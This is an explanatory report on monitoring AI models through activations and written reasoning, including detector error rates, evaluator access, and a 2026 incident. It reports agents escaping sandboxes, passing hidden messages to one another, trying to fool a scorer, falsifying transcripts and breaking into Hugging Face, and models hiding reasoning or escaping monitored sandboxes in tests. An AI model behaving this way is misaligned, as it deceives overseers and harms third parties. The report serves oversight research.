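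All these measurements concern claims about the input, which can be checked against the text. Auditors are most interested in claims about the model, such as that it suspects a test or is trying to mislead a grader. These can't be checked this way, and could be more or less accurate than claims about the input. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it could receive an activation that represents only "engineer", "affair" and "replacement" and infer a suspicion that the original model never had. The summaries used to prepare it may encourage this, because they were Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking. The team acknowledges that the summaries introduced unknown biases.

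A linear method has less capacity to produce made-up explanations, but it can still be wrong. A commenter on *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* tested a J-lens on a model that secretly followed hints. The J-lens scored 0.746 as a detector, against 0.690 for a simple word-count method, and the difference fell short of the margin the commenter had set beforehand. On control texts with no hidden behaviour, it scored 0.591, which the commenter treats as chance.

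The strongest support for NLA descriptions therefore comes from other kinds of evidence, such as the faulty training examples and the attribution graph. Sparse-autoencoder features generally agreed with the descriptions in a separate check, but these features are too broad to confirm specific claims. Agreement with the J-lens also provides limited support because, as the reviewer notes, both methods rely on the structure of the model's word embeddings and could share errors. The reviewer isn't fully convinced that NLAs are good at detecting test awareness.

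Outside Anthropic, *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* similarly argues that auditors should confirm even repeated themes by other means before reporting them as findings. It also warns against rewarding a model during training for activations that the verbaliser describes as harmless. The model could then learn to produce such activations regardless of what it goes on to do.

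## From debugging aid to safety oversight, 2025–2026

A false detail in a description of an activation does little harm if a developer only uses the description to decide where to look next. Such descriptions led Anthropic's researchers to faulty examples in Claude Opus 4.6's training data, and if they had been wrong, the researchers would only have wasted time searching. But an operator who uses them to decide whether to stop a live agent may have only seconds to act and nothing to check them against.

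| | Debugging | Safety oversight |
|---|---|---|
| What people know at the start | Someone has noticed a fault | Possibly nothing |
| What the tool reads | A few prompts, as often as the developer likes | All traffic, usually once |
| Cost of a false alarm | Some of the developer's time | A blocked user, a stopped agent or a wasted investigation, many times a day |
| Cost of a miss | The fault continues, and the developer tries something else | Harm that nobody stops and perhaps nobody discovers |
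| After a model update | Use the tool again if a fault appears | Measure misses and false alarms again before relying on the tool |
| Who reads the result | A developer who knows the model | Software first, then a reviewer who may not know the model |
| What follows | A fix, which the developer can test | A block, a pause or an inquiry, often without a certain answer |

An operator whose monitor stays silent can't tell whether the traffic was safe or the monitor missed something.

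Model updates also matter more for oversight. The directions in a residual stream have no fixed meaning, so a probe trained on one model is useless on another trained from scratch, even if their vectors are the same length. Further training changes less, but it can still shift the probe's scores enough to make the old threshold wrong. Even without an update, a direction may stop working when the task changes. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recommends testing for this first and describes a neuron in BERT that seemed to encode one simple concept until researchers tried a different dataset.

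### One million exchanges

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 10 are dangerous. A detector catches 90% of dangerous exchanges (its *recall*) and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It flags 9 of the dangerous exchanges and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. In general,

share of alarms that are real = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

where r is the recall, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the *base rate*, the proportion of exchanges that are dangerous. The same detector looks very different at other base rates:

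| Traffic | Dangerous exchanges | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exchanges in a balanced test set | 500 | 450 | 0.5 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 exchanges from suspicious accounts | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 ordinary exchanges | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

If a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm, checking the alarms from the million exchanges takes 84 hours and turns up nine real cases. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million with no loss of recall. Alternatively, the operator could use a cascade. If its second stage kept 90% of the real cases and 2% of the false alarms, about 8 real cases and 20 false alarms would remain, which a person could review in an afternoon.

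Such low error rates are hard to measure. To be 95% confident that a detector flags fewer than 9 in a million harmless exchanges, a developer would have to run it on about 333,000 of them with no false alarms, and repeat the test for every new model. Recall is even harder to measure because real attacks are scarce. If a detector catches 9 of only 10 known attacks, its true recall could be anywhere from about 56% to over 99%. Simulated attacks provide more examples but may not resemble real ones.

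*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic introduced in June 2026. After each of Claude's responses, the monitor adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. The server still has the conversation in its key-value cache, so the assessment takes little extra computation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of those it considered high priority. These figures measure agreement with the classifier, so they don't count any harm that both missed.

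A 1% rate would mean about 10,000 false alarms in the million exchanges above. Claude's assessment therefore includes a priority score so that human reviewers can start with the worst cases. A detector with many false alarms can still be useful if nobody treats an alarm as proof of misuse. Anthropic says the method has revealed large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed.

People can also dismiss correct alarms. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer than necessary. The dismissals probably weren't due to faults being rare, since Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its environments during a freeze of about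 a month that began in April 2026. The company is now making it harder for reviewers to dismiss a flag.

### Why demand grew

Most oversight of AI agents relies on text. One language model reads what another does and, where possible, its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes down as it works. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses *monitorability* to mean how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

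In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned in *Loss of Oversight* that current oversight methods were likely to become less effective unless developers acted to preserve them. They drew on 25 expert interviews, published research and their own analysis, and considered five sources of evidence: behaviour, written reasoning, activations and circuits, memory, and training for honesty. Activations were among the sources that could become less useful, so they are not a guaranteed replacement for text. For instance, DeepSeek-V4's parallel residual streams already cause problems for tools designed for a single stream.

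By December, the institute had test results. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures.

One test measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. When the output contains only the answer, a text monitor has no evidence of how the model reached it. A long attack on a computer network is different because it involves many actions that a monitor can observe.

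In another test, the researchers told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models do this in normal use, when no one has asked them to.

The researchers also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what an agent can access, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused the task in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The researchers used a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

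AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes monitoring as still useful, but the institute doubts that other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning. It sees no sign that the trend toward harder-to-monitor systems will reverse by itself.

In *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Mills (2026) reports that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. For example, if a model misbehaves 100 times and its monitor misses 10% of the cases, 10 go undetected. If its successor misbehaves only 50 times but the monitor misses 30%, 15 go undetected, even though the successor is safer by the usual measure.

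Anthropic's interpretability team gave similar reasons for changing its priorities in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The team, which used to focus mainly on fully explaining how neural networks work, now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

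Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Because they can invent details, *AI safety at the frontier* recommends them as a source of hypotheses to check by other means.

Lindsey also cites the need to investigate incidents after they happen, which has little to do with live monitoring. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and what in its situation led to the decision. This is closer to debugging, because the fault is known and there is time to test explanations. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how much such investigations depend on still being able to run the model.

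### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandboxes and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models. In the test, ExploitGym, agents try to exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. Agents began looking for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared service for software packages. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in these messages.

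METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that 1,200 agents used the main message board and 700 of them took part in the attack. Its investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

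The timeline comes from OpenAI's report:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an earlier message board and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm. Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advise that they don't need to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders discover that someone has taken control of the package service, and OpenAI shuts it down |
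| 7–8 July | Testing resumes, and agents find a new way to leave messages |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 19–20 July | Another alarm leads OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents to the attack |

OpenAI therefore had warnings more than two weeks before the breach. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see how important the agents' communication was, and that some early signals could have led to a faster reaction. An activation monitor would have added another alarm, but OpenAI might have responded to it as it did to the one on 27 June.

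### What the investigators could examine

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' full written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. This was too much for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI used similar material in its own investigation of the models' behaviour, reviewing reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of runs.

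Neither investigation seems to have used activations. Henry searched METR's 91 pages for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them, and reports the same result for OpenAI's 51 pages. OpenAI may still have recorded activations, but they played no visible part in the published findings.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a forum discussion of METR's report, quotes METR as saying that it could not query the research model and that, according to OpenAI, the company's own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI had locked away the weights by 23 July and stopped all use of the model on 25 July, four days before METR and Redwood arrived to investigate. This was a sensible way to contain a model that had just attacked another company, but it made experiments on the model impossible.

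Anyone with a model's weights and the exact tokens it processed can recompute its activations, so restricting access to the weights probably mattered more than any failure to save activations. OpenAI says it moved the weights to restricted storage, so it could in principle run the saved transcripts through the model in a sealed environment and apply probes or lenses to the important passages. The agents wouldn't need internet access or the ability to generate new tokens. The method would fail wherever the saved text differed from what the model had read or written.

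Parts of the saved text may be inaccurate. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and they looked for ways to change them. METR found that the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, but OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so its report doesn't address the apparent disagreement.

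Even with access to the weights, existing tools might not have explained much. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes long reasoning and tool use as obstacles, and both were extreme here because the attack took several days and hundreds of agents.

Anthropic also had incidents that summer, and it did look at activations. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three tests run by outside companies, and Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. It was unclear whether the models knew they had reached the real internet. In at least some cases, they had been told everything was simulated, and they may have interpreted contrary evidence in a way that let them continue.

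The models' written reasoning might not settle that question, because a model could have registered the evidence without mentioning it. Anthropic's researchers reran the models with small changes to the situation and inspected the models' internal states. If removing a clue that the internet is real changes both the activations and the behaviour, that is better evidence than either change alone. The company had not reached a final conclusion when it described this work on 31 August.

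### The case for text monitors

OpenAI concluded from the attack on Hugging Face that it needed to read more of its models' reasoning. In a passage that Henry quotes, the company says it believes its current chain-of-thought monitor would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI now also watches more closely which tools its agents use and what they do with them.

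The claim is plausible because the agents did little to hide their intentions in their reasoning. OpenAI describes them as highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the scorer. Ordinary misuse is hard to detect because it is rare, but this test had hundreds of attackers. A monitor that missed nine out of ten could still have found about 70, and finding one might have been enough to stop the test.

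Still, OpenAI tested its monitoring on an incident it already knew about. In preliminary experiments, a separate system that reviews risky actions before they happen would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. But neither result shows how often the monitors would raise false alarms on normal work or whether they would catch a different kind of attack, and alerts help only if someone acts on them.

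Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that when a model reasons in human language, its overseers have a chance to notice when it intends to misbehave, sometimes before it acts. They consider this method imperfect but promising, and want developers to use it alongside other safety methods. They also warn that monitorability may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

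Text also has practical advantages over probes, which give a score without a reason. A reviewer can quote the sentence that triggered the alarm, and someone with no training in machine learning can judge whether it is concerning. A text monitor is also easier to keep using after a model update because the new model still writes in the same language, although its reasoning may be less complete.

Activation monitors therefore have to find something that text monitors miss. *Rogue AI agents*, a forum post on monitoring, similarly argues that being able to interpret something inside a model doesn't show that doing so improves safety more than simpler methods would. Goodfire offers the kind of evidence needed, reporting that its probes caught cheating that a text monitor missed.

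Internal evidence can also change an assessment. When Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from directions related to being tested, some misaligned behaviour appeared. Henry adds that steering in random directions had no such effect, and that most settings gave rates of only 0–5%. The steered model's highest rate was no higher than its predecessor's, which was about 11%. The result shows that the original score of zero was partly due to the model recognising the test, but not that the model was secretly hostile.

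A probe adds more to a text monitor when the two miss different cases. Suppose the text monitor misses 10% of dangerous cases and the probe misses 30%. If their mistakes are independent, the probe catches 70% of the cases that the text monitor misses, so only 3% of dangerous cases get past both. If the probe misses everything that the text monitor misses, the combination still misses 10%, and the probe adds only false alarms. To find out which is closer to the truth, a developer has to test the probe on cases that the text monitor missed.

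Detectors of either kind can become less reliable when someone optimises a model against them or a user tries to evade them. Developers therefore need to keep testing the detectors after deployment.

Companies also use activation monitors for different purposes. According to *AI safety at the frontier*, the probe systems that Anthropic and Google DeepMind described in early 2026 were designed to detect *misuse*, meaning harmful requests from users, rather than *misalignment*, where the model acts against its developer's wishes. Misuse is easier to study because a developer can write or collect harmful requests. Real examples of a model secretly working against its developer are much rarer, and a probe trained on staged examples may learn to recognise the staging.

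By October 2026, OpenAI was using probes to look for misalignment in its own agents. *Rogue AI agents* describes the probes as running on every token the model generates. They are the first layer of a monitoring system, which OpenAI checks as a whole using recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and attempts by testers to get past it.

Internal evidence has so far had a smaller role in formal risk assessments. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) considers whether Claude Mythos Preview might act autonomously in ways that contribute to serious harm. Anthropic judged the risk to be very low, but higher than for earlier models, based on how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and whether monitoring and security would stop it. The evidence included training data, behaviour in tests and experience with previous models. Anthropic says it was "further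 reassured" by a limited amount of interpretability work on recent models, which suggests that this work supported the conclusion but was not essential to it.

### Who can look inside a closed model

Anyone with enough computing power can apply the tools in this report to an open model. For closed models such as Claude and GPT-6, access depends on the developer.

Ordinary customers of closed models receive only text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens, so they can build text monitors but can't run a probe. *Rogue AI agents* points out that this gives the developers an advantage over their customers and outside researchers. A bank that uses a closed model has to trust the developer's internal monitoring or do without it.

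As a partial substitute, Henry suggests running a smaller open model on the same text and reading its activations. This could work for properties visible in the text, such as the invented facts that Obeso and colleagues' probes detected in other models' writing. But the open model can't reveal what the closed model computed and never wrote down, and learning that is the main reason for wanting activations.

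Outside evaluators have begun to get more access. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four *embedded assessors*. Three of them, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, evaluate AI systems. The fourth is Goodfire, the interpretability company whose work on neurons and probes appears in earlier sections. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

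Goodfire's inclusion is notable because the company specializes in examining activations. But an embedded assessor has access to activations only if the agreed scope includes it.

Anthropic, by contrast, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. It compared the six to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the METR staff's reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

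monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, set out what such evaluators should check, based on Apollo Research's approach. They propose six claims about a developer's monitoring system. The first three are that monitors cover every internal use of the company's models, that they would detect a model operating outside the company's control, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. The last of these matters because developers often build monitors from their own models, which could share the faults they are supposed to detect.

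The first claim would have been false at OpenAI in July, when the chain-of-thought monitor wasn't running on the tests that led to the attack. METR reported in October, in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, that OpenAI's system also didn't cover reinforcement learning runs when METR began testing it. OpenAI says it now monitors all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator can check this kind of coverage without reading the model's activations.

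According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants incident investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, see complete transcripts or environments, search training data for similar behaviour, and interview staff. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests training models without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Investigators who control the software running a model can also record its activations, whereas an ordinary API would give them only text.

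Companies grant all of this access voluntarily. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its work on the Hugging Face incident, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that some of its drafting, editing and redaction decisions were affected by its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators.
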